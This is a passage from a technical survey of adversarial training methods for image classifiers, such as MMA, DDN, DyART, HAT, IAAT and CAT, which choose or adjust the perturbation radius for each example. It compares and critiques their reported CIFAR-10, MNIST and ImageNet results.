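1. Run PGD at the image's stored radius $\varepsilon_i$ and keep the direction of the result.
2. If the altered image is misclassified, use bisection between zero and the current length to find where the line in that direction crosses the boundary.
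3. If the altered image is still classified correctly, search outwards along the same line, up to a maximum of $1.05\,d_{\max}$.
4. Store the length at the crossing as the new $\varepsilon_i$, which is the starting radius for this image in the next epoch.

On CIFAR-10, PGD takes ten steps of length $2.5\,\varepsilon_i/10$, so the step size scales with the radius. Ten bisection steps then shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the direction of the perturbation.

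On the ellipse, a fully converged PGD run from $(2,2)$ with a radius of 2 ends well inside the misclassified region. The line towards that point crosses the boundary at a distance of 1.442, while the nearest boundary point is 1.419 away. The perturbation is about 1.6% too long because the direction that gives the highest loss at a distance of 2 isn't the direction of the nearest boundary point. A very small radius, such as 0.05, also misses the nearest boundary point, because PGD then follows the gradient at the starting point almost exactly, and the line in that direction crosses the boundary at about 1.47.

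The stored radius corrects much of this error. If the boundary has not moved by the next epoch, PGD starts at 1.442, and the new crossing is at 1.419. When the radius equals the true margin, the loss in the ball is highest at $\delta^*$, so a nearly correct radius leads to a nearly correct direction. In real training, however, the boundary moves between epochs, and a ten-step run may settle on a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. Other searches can replace AN-PGD without changing the rest of the method, and Ding and colleagues name DDN as one.

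### The soft margin and the training loss

The gradient of $L$ jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the highest score, and this made training unstable. MMA therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth version, the soft logit margin:

$$L^{\text{soft}}=\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{f_j}-f_y,\qquad L\;\le\;L^{\text{soft}}\;\le\;L+\log(K-1).$$

The soft version is zero exactly when the correct class has a probability of one half. If the correct class scores 3 and the nine other classes score 1 each, the classifier is right by a lead of 2, but the correct class has a probability of only 0.45, so AN-PGD treats the perturbation as too long. The soft margin is never longer than the true margin, and the two are nearly equal when one wrong class scores much higher than the other wrong classes.

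For the weight update, MMA uses the cross-entropy, whose gradient is $(1-p_y)$ times that of the soft margin loss. If the search locates the soft boundary exactly, this factor is one half for every image, so using cross-entropy scales all the adversarial gradients equally. Each adversarial image then has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$ before the update. Fixed-radius training at 8/255 can produce far higher losses on images with small margins, because PGD moves them far past the decision boundary.

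The final loss is one third ordinary clean loss over the whole batch and two thirds MMA loss. It treats images differently according to their current state:

| Image | Weight on the clean image | Weight on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, margin below $d_{\max}$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct, margin $d_{\max}$ or more | 1/3 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues tried three mixtures in early $L_\infty$ experiments on CIFAR-10, chose this one for its results, and used it for everything else. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) classes MMA as margin maximisation, which it separates from methods that train directly on adversarial examples. In this final form, though, MMA is adversarial training with a radius that follows each image's margin.

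### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used $L_\infty$ perturbations and a 28-layer wide residual network. In the model names below, the number is the threshold $d_{\max}$ for MMA or the fixed radius for PGD training, in units of 1/255. PGDLS is PGD training with a radius that grows linearly from zero to its final value over 50 epochs.

The team tested each image with ten 100-step PGD attacks made on the model itself and 310 more made on the other models, and counted the image as robust only if every attack failed. The second-to-last column averages the results over the eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255, and the last column also includes clean accuracy in the average.

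| Model | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | Robust average | Average with clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 20.03% | 27.27% |
| PGD-12 | 77.86% | 48.22% | 18.67% | 22.34% | 28.51% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 23.21% | 28.28% |
| PGD-24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.83% | 9.95% |
| PGDLS-24 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 22.55% | 26.53% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 19.15% | 26.87% |
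| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 21.65% | 28.86% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 22.51% | 29.39% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 23.65% | 30.46% |

MMA-32 has 0.8 points less clean accuracy than PGD-8 and 0.7 points more robust accuracy at the usual test radius of 8/255. The difference is within the noise between runs. A second MMA-32 model, trained from a different random seed, reached 84.76% clean and 45.95% robust accuracy, both below PGD-8. MMA-20 does slightly better than PGD-8 on both measures, but its second run reached only 46.11% robust accuracy at 8/255.

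The gain is clearer under larger perturbations. At 16/255, the two MMA-32 models classified 18.9% and 18.2% of the images correctly, about six points more than PGD-8. PGD-12 did about as well at that radius and scored higher at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was 6.5 points lower than MMA-32's. MMA gives a better balance over a range of radii, which is useful when the attacker's strength is unknown. For a defence that only has to meet the 8/255 benchmark, these results give little reason to prefer MMA to PGD-8.

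MMA is also much less sensitive to $d_{\max}$ than fixed-radius training is to its radius. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, while doubling the fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16. A threshold of 32/255 is higher than the margin the network can achieve on almost any image, but the network still trains on each image at a radius near its current margin, not at 32/255. The high threshold only means that few images drop out of the adversarial loss.

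Ding and colleagues also compared MMA training with majority votes among several PGD-trained models. The vote among models trained at fixed radii reached 87.38% clean accuracy and 46.95% accuracy under attacks of radius 8/255, close to a single MMA model. They caution that their attacks on the combined models may have been too weak.

### Raising one radius for all images

PGD-24 failed to train. Its accuracy was about 10%, which a classifier would get by giving every image the same label. PGD-28 and PGD-32 scored exactly 10.00% at every radius. When the radius was increased gradually to 24/255, the model reached 58.36% clean accuracy and 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255, so the large radius prevented training only when it was used from the start. Increasing the radius gradually made little difference for training at 8/255, where PGDLS-8 reached 85.63% clean accuracy and 46.19% robust accuracy.

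MMA also starts with small perturbations and enlarges them, so some of its advantage over a large fixed radius could come from this gradual increase rather than from giving each image its own radius. On MNIST in $L_\infty$, the gradual increase seems to account for all of the advantage. Training at a fixed radius of 0.45 collapsed to 11.35% accuracy, but with the gradual increase the model reached 98.89% clean accuracy and 87.28% at a radius of 0.4, compared with 98.95% and 85.24% for MMA. Ding and colleagues conclude that a schedule shared by all images is enough for this task.

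On CIFAR-10, a schedule does not reproduce MMA's balance between clean and robust accuracy. PGDLS-12 comes closest in robustness, with 48.08% at 8/255 and 17.86% at 16/255, but its clean accuracy is 79.39%, five points below MMA-32's.

### Comparison with TRADES

TRADES uses one radius for all images and changes the loss. Its clean accuracy is close to MMA-32's, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 5.7 points higher. It is still ahead at 12/255, with 33.04% against 31.49%, and trails by less than two points at each radius from 16/255 upwards. TRADES also has the higher average over all radii, the measure on which MMA compares best with PGD training.

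Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES model instead of training one themselves, so differences in the networks and training settings may account for part of the gap. The comparison still makes it doubtful that choosing a radius for each example was the most effective improvement available at the time. Ding and colleagues note that the two ideas are independent and could be combined.

### Attacks that PGD misses on MMA models

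Attacks made on one network often work on another. Adding these transferred attacks to the direct PGD attacks lowered the PGD-8 model's robust accuracy at 8/255 by only 0.02 points. It lowered the MMA-32 model's by 3.02 points at 8/255, from 50.20% to 47.18%, and by 11.1 points at 16/255, from 30.01% to 18.91%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who attacks a substitute, so the direct PGD attacks must have missed many successful perturbations on the MMA model.

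The gap was larger without the clean part of the loss. A model trained on the MMA loss alone, with the same threshold, fell from 53.70% to 46.31% at 8/255. Plots of the loss between clean images and failed PGD perturbations were unusually flat. A flat loss gives PGD little gradient to follow, and because AN-PGD relies on PGD, the flatness also worsens the margin estimates during training. An overestimated margin can lead the network to train on a perturbation in the wrong direction or drop an image from the adversarial loss too soon.

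Adding the clean loss makes the slopes steeper and the training attack stronger. Surprisingly, it also lowers clean accuracy, from 86.11% to 84.36% in the first pair of runs, while raising average robust accuracy from 21.14% to 22.51%. The gain in robust accuracy comes at larger radii. At 8/255, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points with one seed and fell by 1.2 with the other.

To test whether the MMA models seemed robust only because their gradients were misleading (gradient masking), Ding and colleagues ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing scores at nearby random points, on the first 100 test images. SPSA found no successful perturbation at 8/255 where PGD had failed, and they concluded that gradient masking was unlikely. This is weak evidence, because transferred attacks on MMA-32 had found successful perturbations that direct PGD missed for about 3% of all test images.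 SPSA should therefore have found about three among 100 typical images, and it probably missed them too. All these figures also predate AutoAttack.

### Does MMA enlarge the smallest margins?

The theorem on fixed-radius training suggests that training with a large radius should hurt images with small margins most. To test this, Ding and colleagues measured the $L_2$ margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch, using a 1,000-step DDN search. They compared MMA with $d_{\max}=3$ and PGD training at a fixed radius of 2.5. By the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under PGD training, against 20.4% under MMA. PGD training had also pushed some margins beyond 2.5. They interpret this as a sign that fixed-radius training stops increasing the margins of difficult images and extends margins that are already large.

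The radius of 2.5 makes this a favourable comparison for MMA, because that model labels only 65% of clean test images correctly and the MMA model 82%. Misclassified images have a margin of zero, so a difference of this size in clean accuracy could account for nearly all the difference in small margins. Measurements with the Carlini–Wagner attack on the first 1,000 test images allow a fairer comparison:

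| Model ($L_2$) | Clean | Mean margin | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}=2.0$ | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| PGD, radius 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}=3.0$ | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 |

At about 84% clean accuracy, the two methods produce almost the same distribution of margins, and the fixed radius does slightly better at the lower end. The small margins under PGD training at 2.5 therefore seem to come more from a badly chosen radius than from using one radius for all images. MMA's advantage in $L_2$ is that a poor choice of $d_{\max}$ does less harm than a poor choice of $\varepsilon$. A fixed-radius model also has the largest mean margin in the table, although MMA is the method designed to maximise the average.

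MMA did better on MNIST in $L_2$. With $d_{\max}=4$ it had 98.5% clean accuracy and a mean margin of 2.67. The best mean margin among the fixed-radius models was 2.54, at a radius of 3, with 96.8% clean accuracy.

### Training on DDN examples

At about the same time, Rony and colleagues used their DDN attack to search for minimal perturbations during training. Their loss is the cross-entropy at the closest adversarial example the search finds. If the perturbation is larger than a set limit, they first shorten it to that limit, which is 2.4 in $L_2$ for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10. Each image's radius is therefore approximately the smaller of its margin and the limit.

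DDN training treats images far from the decision boundary differently from MMA. If both limits are 1 and an image's margin is 1.4, DDN training still uses a perturbation of length 1, while MMA drops the image's adversarial term. Rony and colleagues offer the intuition that each step pushes the boundary away from the image. They acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of fixed-radius training, but point out that PGD only approximates the maximum those guarantees require.

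Each training step used 100 DDN iterations. To keep the time manageable on CIFAR-10, they first trained the network on clean images for 200 epochs and then used DDN examples for only 30 more. They compared the results with the public models from Mądry and colleagues, keeping for each image the smallest perturbation found by DDN, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Robust at the smaller $L_2$ radius | Robust at the larger $L_2$ radius |
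|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | 98.53% | 67.3% (1.5) | 38.6% (2.0) |
| MNIST | DDN | 99.01% | 87.2% (1.5) | 74.8% (2.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 56.1% (0.5) | 24.4% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 89.0% | 67.6% (0.5) | 39.9% (1.0) |

These differences are large, but the models from Mądry and colleagues were trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations and tested against $L_2$ perturbations. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of individual radii from the effect of training on the norm used in the test.

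Ding and colleagues later tested the same CIFAR-10 DDN model alongside networks trained with $L_2$ perturbations. Its accuracy was 89.05% on clean images, 66.51% at a radius of 0.5 and 39.02% at 1.0. A PGD model trained with a fixed radius of 0.5 reached 89.10%, 65.61% and 33.21%. The DDN model's advantage at 0.5 was therefore only 0.9 points, down from 11.5 in the earlier comparison, but it was still nearly 6 points at 1.0. The DDN model also used a wider network than the PGD model. MMA with $d_{\max}=1$ used the narrower network and came close to the DDN model, with 88.02% clean accuracy, 66.18% at 0.5 and 37.75% at 1.0.

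More accurate searches can replace DDN in this scheme. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained networks on examples from SuperDeepFool and claim state-of-the-art robustness to minimal $L_2$ perturbations.

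## Can training move the decision boundary away from every example at once?

According to MMA's margin gradient, lowering the loss at an image's nearest boundary point increases that image's margin. But all images share the same weights, so an update that increases one image's margin can reduce another's.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, with deer on the left, birds on the right and the decision boundary between them. In units of 1/255, a training bird is 2 from the boundary and a training deer is 10. Moving the boundary 4 towards the deer raises the bird's margin to 6 and lowers the deer's to 6. The margins add up to 12 wherever the boundary lies between the two examples, so no update can increase both.

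A neural network can bend its boundary, so it doesn't have to shrink one example's margin to widen another's. The CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart that a boundary could stay at least about 27/255 from every one of them. Gradient descent may still move the boundary closer to some of them during training.

### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. They treat training as continuous motion of the weights and ask how fast each image's margin is changing. Let $m$ be the correct class's lead in score, $\hat x_i$ the boundary point nearest to image $i$, and $\dot\theta$ the rate at which the weights are changing. The speed is

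$$s_i=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x_i,\theta)\cdot\dot\theta}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x_i,\theta)\|_q},$$

with $q=1$ for $L_\infty$ margins and $q=2$ for $L_2$. A positive speed means that the boundary is moving away from the image. The numerator is the rate at which the correct class gains score at the old boundary point. The denominator converts that gain into distance, because a steep score regains a given amount over a shorter distance. In the deer and bird example, moving the boundary left at speed 1 gives the bird a speed of $+1$ and the deer a speed of $-1$.

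The formula also shows where the conflict comes from. If gradient descent lowers a sum of losses $\ell_j$, one for each training image, then $\dot\theta=-\sum_j\nabla_\theta\ell_j$ and the numerator becomes

$$-\sum_j \nabla_\theta m(\hat x_i,\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell_j.$$

Each image $j$ adds a term to the speed at image $i$. The term is negative when lowering the loss on $j$ also lowers the correct class's lead at $\hat x_i$. With two classes, an image trained at its own nearest boundary point never contributes a negative term to its own speed, so any loss of margin must come from the other images. Fixed-radius training does not have this guarantee, because PGD's altered image is usually not at $\hat x_i$.

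Xu and colleagues computed the speeds during ordinary adversarial training for vulnerable images, those with margins below 8/255. These images most need larger margins, but in two measurements the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% and 29.4% of them. That is still much better than an update unrelated to an image's margin, which would bring the boundary closer about half the time.

However, a speed describes only one moment, and an image can lose margin in one update and regain it in the next. The figures therefore don't show that 29% of vulnerable images end training with smaller margins than they had before. Showing lasting harm would require following the same images over many epochs.

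### DyART: more weight on small margins

Xu and colleagues' method, Dynamics-aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a term to the ordinary loss on clean images. For every correctly classified image with margin $d_i$, the term is

$$h(d_i)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha d_i} & \text{if } d_i<r_0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Like $d_{\max}$ in MMA, $r_0$ is the threshold beyond which an image's margin no longer affects this term. Below this threshold, the slope of $h$ is $-e^{-\alpha d_i}$, so the same increase in margin lowers $h$ more when the margin is small.

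Unlike DyART, MMA gives the two margins in the deer and bird example equal weight. With a threshold of 12, its objective is $(12-2)+(12-10)=12$ before the boundary moves and $6+6=12$ afterwards, so the move does not improve it. With $\alpha=0.1$ per brightness step, the move lowers DyART's term from about 11.9 to 11.0, so minimising the term favours it. At the start, DyART gives the bird's margin about 2.2 times the weight of the deer's.

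Favouring small margins doesn't necessarily improve a benchmark score, though. Before the move, the deer withstands attacks of size 8 and the bird doesn't. Afterwards, both margins are 6, so neither image withstands attacks of that size. Equalising the margins raises the score at test radii from 2 up to 6 and lowers it from 6 up to 10. Favouring small margins makes most sense when the network can increase them without pushing others below the test radius.

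DyART needs the nearest boundary point for every image it trains on this way. Like MMA, it softens the boundary first, but with an adjustable constant $\beta$:

$$m_\beta(x)=f_y(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\beta f_j(x)}.$$

The softened boundary is the set of points where $m_\beta=0$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives MMA's soft margin. In the earlier example of a correct class that leads each of nine others by 2, increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 5 raises the soft lead from about $-0.2$ to 1.56. A larger $\beta$ brings the softened boundary closer to the true one but makes the gradient of $m_\beta$ change more abruptly.

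DyART finds the nearest points on this boundary with a search adapted from FAB. Since one function now represents all the wrong classes, a linear approximation of the boundary takes one gradient instead of one for each class. The weight update then follows

$$-\nabla_\theta h(d_i)=e^{-\alpha d_i}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta m_\beta(\hat x_i,\theta)}{\|\nabla_x m_\beta(\hat x_i,\theta)\|_q}.$$

Unlike MMA, DyART keeps the denominator, so the update uses the actual gradient of the softened margin.

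Xu and colleagues tested DyART with AutoAttack on WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-18. They report that it was more robust than leading defences of the time across a range of radii on CIFAR-10 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. They also report that DyART reduces the conflict between margins.

The gain doesn't seem to depend much on the preference for small margins. Setting $\alpha=0$ makes the exponential equal to 1, so all margins below $r_0$ count equally, and versions trained this way did about as well at 8/255. This may be partly because the margins are such small numbers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, 8/255 is only 0.031, so $\alpha$ has to be about 25 to give an image with a margin of 1/255 twice the weight of one at 8/255. With $\alpha=0$, DyART's margin term has the same slope as MMA's, so the possible sources of any advantage over MMA are the more accurate gradient, the softened boundary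 and the better search.

### Margins that are larger than needed

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training increases the margin along certain adversarial directions by more than robustness requires. They argue that this lowers clean accuracy.

In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) define the margin along a direction as the distance from the image to the boundary along a straight line in that direction. The input margin is the smallest of these distances over all directions. For an image at the centre of the ellipse $a^2/4+b^2=1$, the boundary is 1 away vertically and 2 away horizontally. If attacks have an $L_2$ radius just under 1, the horizontal margin is about twice what is needed. Moving the sides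 in to 1.2 from the centre would leave the image just as robust, and it would improve clean accuracy if images of another class lie in the space this frees.

Their method, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds a third term to the TRADES loss. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write the full loss for one image as

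$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x^{\text{help}}),\,\hat y\big),\qquad x^{\text{help}}=x+2(x'-x).$$

Here $x'$ is the image that PGD produces, and the helper example $x^{\text{help}}$ lies twice as far from the original in the same direction. The helper example's label $\hat y$ is the one that a second network, trained only on clean images, predicts for $x'$.

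If the second network classifies a bird image attacked at a radius of 8/255 as a cat, the TRADES term trains the network being trained to keep its prediction at 8/255, while the helper term trains it to predict "cat" at 16/255. Together, the two terms put the boundary between those distances. A person would usually still see a bird at 16/255, so the helper's label is deliberately wrong. It pulls the boundary back towards where ordinary training would put it, since ordinary training gives higher clean accuracy.

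This depends on the attack also fooling the second network. PGD creates $x'$ to change the predictions of the network being trained, so the second network may still label it "bird". If it does, the helper term trains the first network to predict "bird" at 16/255, which pushes the boundary further out instead of pulling it in.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Yang, Kong and Kim provide an independent check with a WideResNet-34-10, averaging three runs of each method. Their own method, ARoW, multiplies the KL term by $2(1-p_y(x'))$, so that images on which the attack does more damage count for more:

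| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.02% | 53.98% | 62.20% | 28.66% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 54.31% | 62.23% | 29.07% |
| HAT | 86.98% | 54.63% | 60.42% | 29.42% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 55.15% | 62.38% | 30.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the helper term raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points over TRADES and robust accuracy by 0.3. That supports the original claim, although PGD training reached the same clean accuracy with robust accuracy only 0.65 points lower than HAT's. On CIFAR-100, HAT lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.35 points of robust accuracy, which is the ordinary trade-off it was designed to improve. This is possibly because a network trained on clean images makes more mistakes with a hundred classes, so its labels are a poorer guide to where the boundary should be.

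Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, also use helper examples, which they obtain with minimal extra computation while generating the usual attack. Existing remedies for robust overfitting, including early stopping, lower clean accuracy more than standard adversarial training does, so Hameed and Buesser added the helpers to those remedies. They report that the helpers raised clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

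### Small margins or excessive ones?

Both diagnoses can be true, even of one image, because the boundary may be too close in one direction and needlessly far away in another. But Xu and colleagues' diagnosis implies that training should enlarge the smallest margins, while Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's implies that it should reduce margins that already exceed the attack radius. DyART does only the first. Its added term stops rewarding margins beyond the threshold $r_0$, but it doesn't reduce them.

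Liang and colleagues connect excessive margins to the choice of radius. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at several fixed radii and found that as the radius grew, robust accuracy improved by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. They attribute this partly to using the same radius for every image, which pushes images near the boundary far into another class's region. But the same curves would appear if a larger radius made every image slightly harder to fit, so test-set averages can't establish the cause.

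Liang and colleagues' remedy, Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training, estimates margins by running DeepFool on a network already trained at 8/255. Misclassified images get a radius of zero. The 40% of correctly classified images with the smallest margins get the largest margin in their group, the next 30% get their group's average, and the top 30% get their group's smallest. If the 40th and 70th percentiles were 6/255 and 10/255, the nonzero radii would lie between about 6/255 and 10/255, and an image with a margin of 1/255 would train at 6/255. This range is much narrower than MMA's, but training still pushes the most vulnerable images well past the boundary. Liang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art clean and robust accuracy on SVHN as of 2022. Their method also trains the network to match the scores of a second network trained at 6/255, so the individual radii may not be responsible for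 the gain.

As of 2026, researchers have not settled how to treat images near the boundary. *Robust Alignment* (2026) contrasts GAIRAT and MAIL, which emphasise these images, with MMA and HAT, which it describes as favouring smaller perturbations or weights for them. MMA only partly fits this division. It gives images near the boundary small perturbations, but it also drops the adversarial loss for images far from the boundary, which increases the relative influence of the near ones.

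ARoW emphasises vulnerable images and beat HAT on all four measures in the table, which favours the small-margin diagnosis. But ARoW also softens the training labels in its clean loss, which could account for some of the difference. MMA's results count against a strong version of the excessive-margin diagnosis, because MMA-32 was clearly more robust than PGD-8 at 16/255 with almost the same clean accuracy. Evidently, many margins can extend well beyond 8/255 with little loss of clean accuracy, although this comparison doesn't isolate the directions that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli have in mind.

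Testing HAT at larger radii would be more direct. If HAT works by removing excess margin, its robust accuracy should hold at 8/255 but fall relative to TRADES at some radius between 8/255 and 16/255. If it doesn't fall, the helper examples must be raising clean accuracy in some other way. A second experiment could use helper examples only for images with margins well above 8/255, then only for those below it. If excessive margin is the problem, the first group should produce most of the gain in clean accuracy.

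For small margins, the matching test is to follow individual images. If conflict between updates limits robustness, the images that DyART makes robust at 8/255 should mostly be ones whose margins ordinary adversarial training repeatedly reduced. If their margins were already growing instead, DyART has sped up ordinary training without resolving the conflict.

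## How can radii be adjusted during training without a full search?

MMA searches for the decision boundary again for every correctly classified image in each training batch. A simpler option is to store one radius per image and adjust it slightly each epoch, depending on whether PGD succeeds at nearby radii. Balaji and colleagues, who argued that a radius of 8/255 is infeasible for some images, call their version Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT).

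### IAAT: one small correction per epoch

If $r$ is the stored radius, IAAT updates it once per epoch as follows:

1. Run PGD at $r+\gamma$. If the network still gives the correct label, the candidate radius is $r+\gamma$.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at $r$. If the network withstands this attack, the candidate is $r$.
3. Otherwise, the candidate is $r-\gamma$, with no further test.
4. Store $(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\times\text{candidate}$ as the new radius.

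The network then trains on a PGD image made at the new radius. As in MMA, if it misclassifies the unperturbed image, it trains on only that clean version. The tests require one or two PGD runs in addition to the one that makes the training image.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, $\gamma$ is 1.9/255 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so a radius moves by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. Suppose an image has a margin of 5/255 for 25 epochs, and the margin then jumps to 12/255, perhaps because a cut in the learning rate has improved the network. If PGD always finds a misclassified input when there is one, the stored radius develops like this, in units of 1/255:

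| Epoch | Margin during the preceding epochs | Stored radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.10 |
| 16 | 5 | 4.96 |
| 25 | 5 | 4.96 |
| 35 | 12 | 6.86 |
| 50 | 12 | 9.71 |

The radius takes 16 epochs to fall below the first margin. It then stays at 4.96, because PGD fails there but succeeds at 6.86. After the margin jumps, the radius climbs by 0.19 per epoch and is still more than 2 below the margin at epoch 50. It stops three epochs later at 10.28, because PGD succeeds at 12.18. A falling radius therefore settles just below the margin, while a rising one can settle up to 1.9 below it.

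*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes a simpler rule, also given in the text of Balaji and colleagues' paper, that raises the radius after a failed attack and lowers it after a successful one. Because the rule changes the radius after every attack, the radius keeps moving back and forth across the margin.

*Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (2021) criticises IAAT's fixed step because a large step can end far from the boundary, while small steps require many attacks. IAAT spreads its steps over epochs, so a small step mostly causes delay, about five epochs for each 1/255 change in radius. IAAT tests at most two radii per image in an epoch, although Fakorede and colleagues call it an exhaustive search.

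A newly initialised network misclassifies most images, so without a warm-up the radii would start shrinking immediately. IAAT therefore first trains with a uniform radius of 8/255, for 5 of 200 epochs with ResNet-18 and 10 of 110 with the larger WideResNet-32-10.

### IAAT's results

The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, as Balaji and colleagues measured them:

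| Dataset and network | Fixed 8/255 | IAAT | IAAT without warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% / 42.36% | 87.26% / 41.16% | 89.62% / 38.08% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% / 44.84% | 91.34% / 46.54% | 92.62% / 41.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% / 19.91% | 63.90% / 17.11% | 68.34% / 13.30% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% / 25.49% | 68.80% / 24.36% | 75.48% / 13.71% |

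IAAT gained about four points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about nine on CIFAR-100. The exact gain for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet is unclear because its clean accuracy is 91.34% in the main results but 90.67% in two other comparisons, although its accuracy under attack is the same in all three. Balaji and colleagues call the loss of robustness on CIFAR-100 marginal, but ResNet-18 lost a seventh of its robust accuracy.

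Lowering a fixed radius also raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness. To rule this out as the explanation for IAAT's higher clean accuracy, the team trained CIFAR networks at every whole-number radius from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted clean against robust accuracy. IAAT lay above the resulting curve, with and without the warm-up. Its average radius also settled at around 11/255, higher than the usual fixed radius, so it did not gain clean accuracy by using smaller radii on average.

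Much of IAAT's robustness depends on its warm-up, a short period of ordinary fixed-radius training before the radii begin to change. On CIFAR-100, the warm-up raised the WideResNet's robust accuracy by more than ten points and lowered its clean accuracy by nearly seven.

Mixup adversarial training, which trains on blends of pairs of images and uses no individual radii, reached 89.47% clean and 38.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, ResNet-18. These results are almost the same as those of IAAT without warm-up. On the WideResNet, the two methods had the same clean accuracy, but IAAT without warm-up was nearly five points more robust.

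For ImageNet the team used a fixed radius of 16/255 as the baseline and tested with attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. Such attacks are easier to resist than attacks that may cause any error. ResNet-50 gave these results:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| IAAT | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

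On ImageNet, IAAT does much better than training with one fixed radius against small perturbations and much worse against large ones. A smaller fixed radius would probably do the same, but the comparison doesn't include one, so the results don't show that individual radii help there.

### CAT: radii that only grow, with softer labels

Customized Adversarial Training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) starts every radius at zero and never lowers it. Each time an image comes up, PGD attacks it at $\varepsilon_i+\eta$, where $\eta=0.005$ (about 1.3/255). The radius grows by $\eta$ only if the attack fails, and it is capped at 8/255. An image that resists every attack reaches the cap in seven epochs.

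CAT trains on the image produced by the attack that tests the radius, so it needs no additional PGD run. The published algorithm updates the weights on this image even when the attack has succeeded, so training goes slightly past the stored radius. An image at the cap trains at about 9.3/255.

Cheng and colleagues motivate smaller radii with a generalisation experiment. They trained VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, at fixed radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and attacked all three models at 0.01. Accuracy on the training images stayed above 99%, but test accuracy fell from 69.79% to 69.06% to 66.04% as the training radius grew. Training at a larger radius did not protect the test images in this experiment, although it might be expected to because margins shrink from training to test images.

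CAT's second component changes the label. Standard training demands full confidence in the correct class even for a perturbed image. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is wrong near the boundary, where a perfect classifier with two classes should give each a probability of one half. CAT's target is

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u,\qquad c=10,$$

where $y_i$ puts all the probability on the correct class and $u$ is a random set of class probabilities. At the cap of 8/255, $c\,\varepsilon_i$ is 0.31. With ten classes, the correct class then has an average target of about 0.72 and each of the others about 0.03.

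This rule doesn't quite follow from the argument about the boundary. An image whose radius has stopped at 0.005 lies close to the boundary, yet its label is softened by only 5%. An image with a margin of 20/255 trains at the cap, far from the boundary, and gets the softest label. If softer labels help, they may do so for another reason, such as discouraging overconfidence in general.

In an ablation with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues found that neither per-example radii nor softened labels alone significantly raised robust accuracy over standard adversarial training, but the two together did. They suggest that IAAT and MMA gained little robustness because those methods left the labels unchanged.

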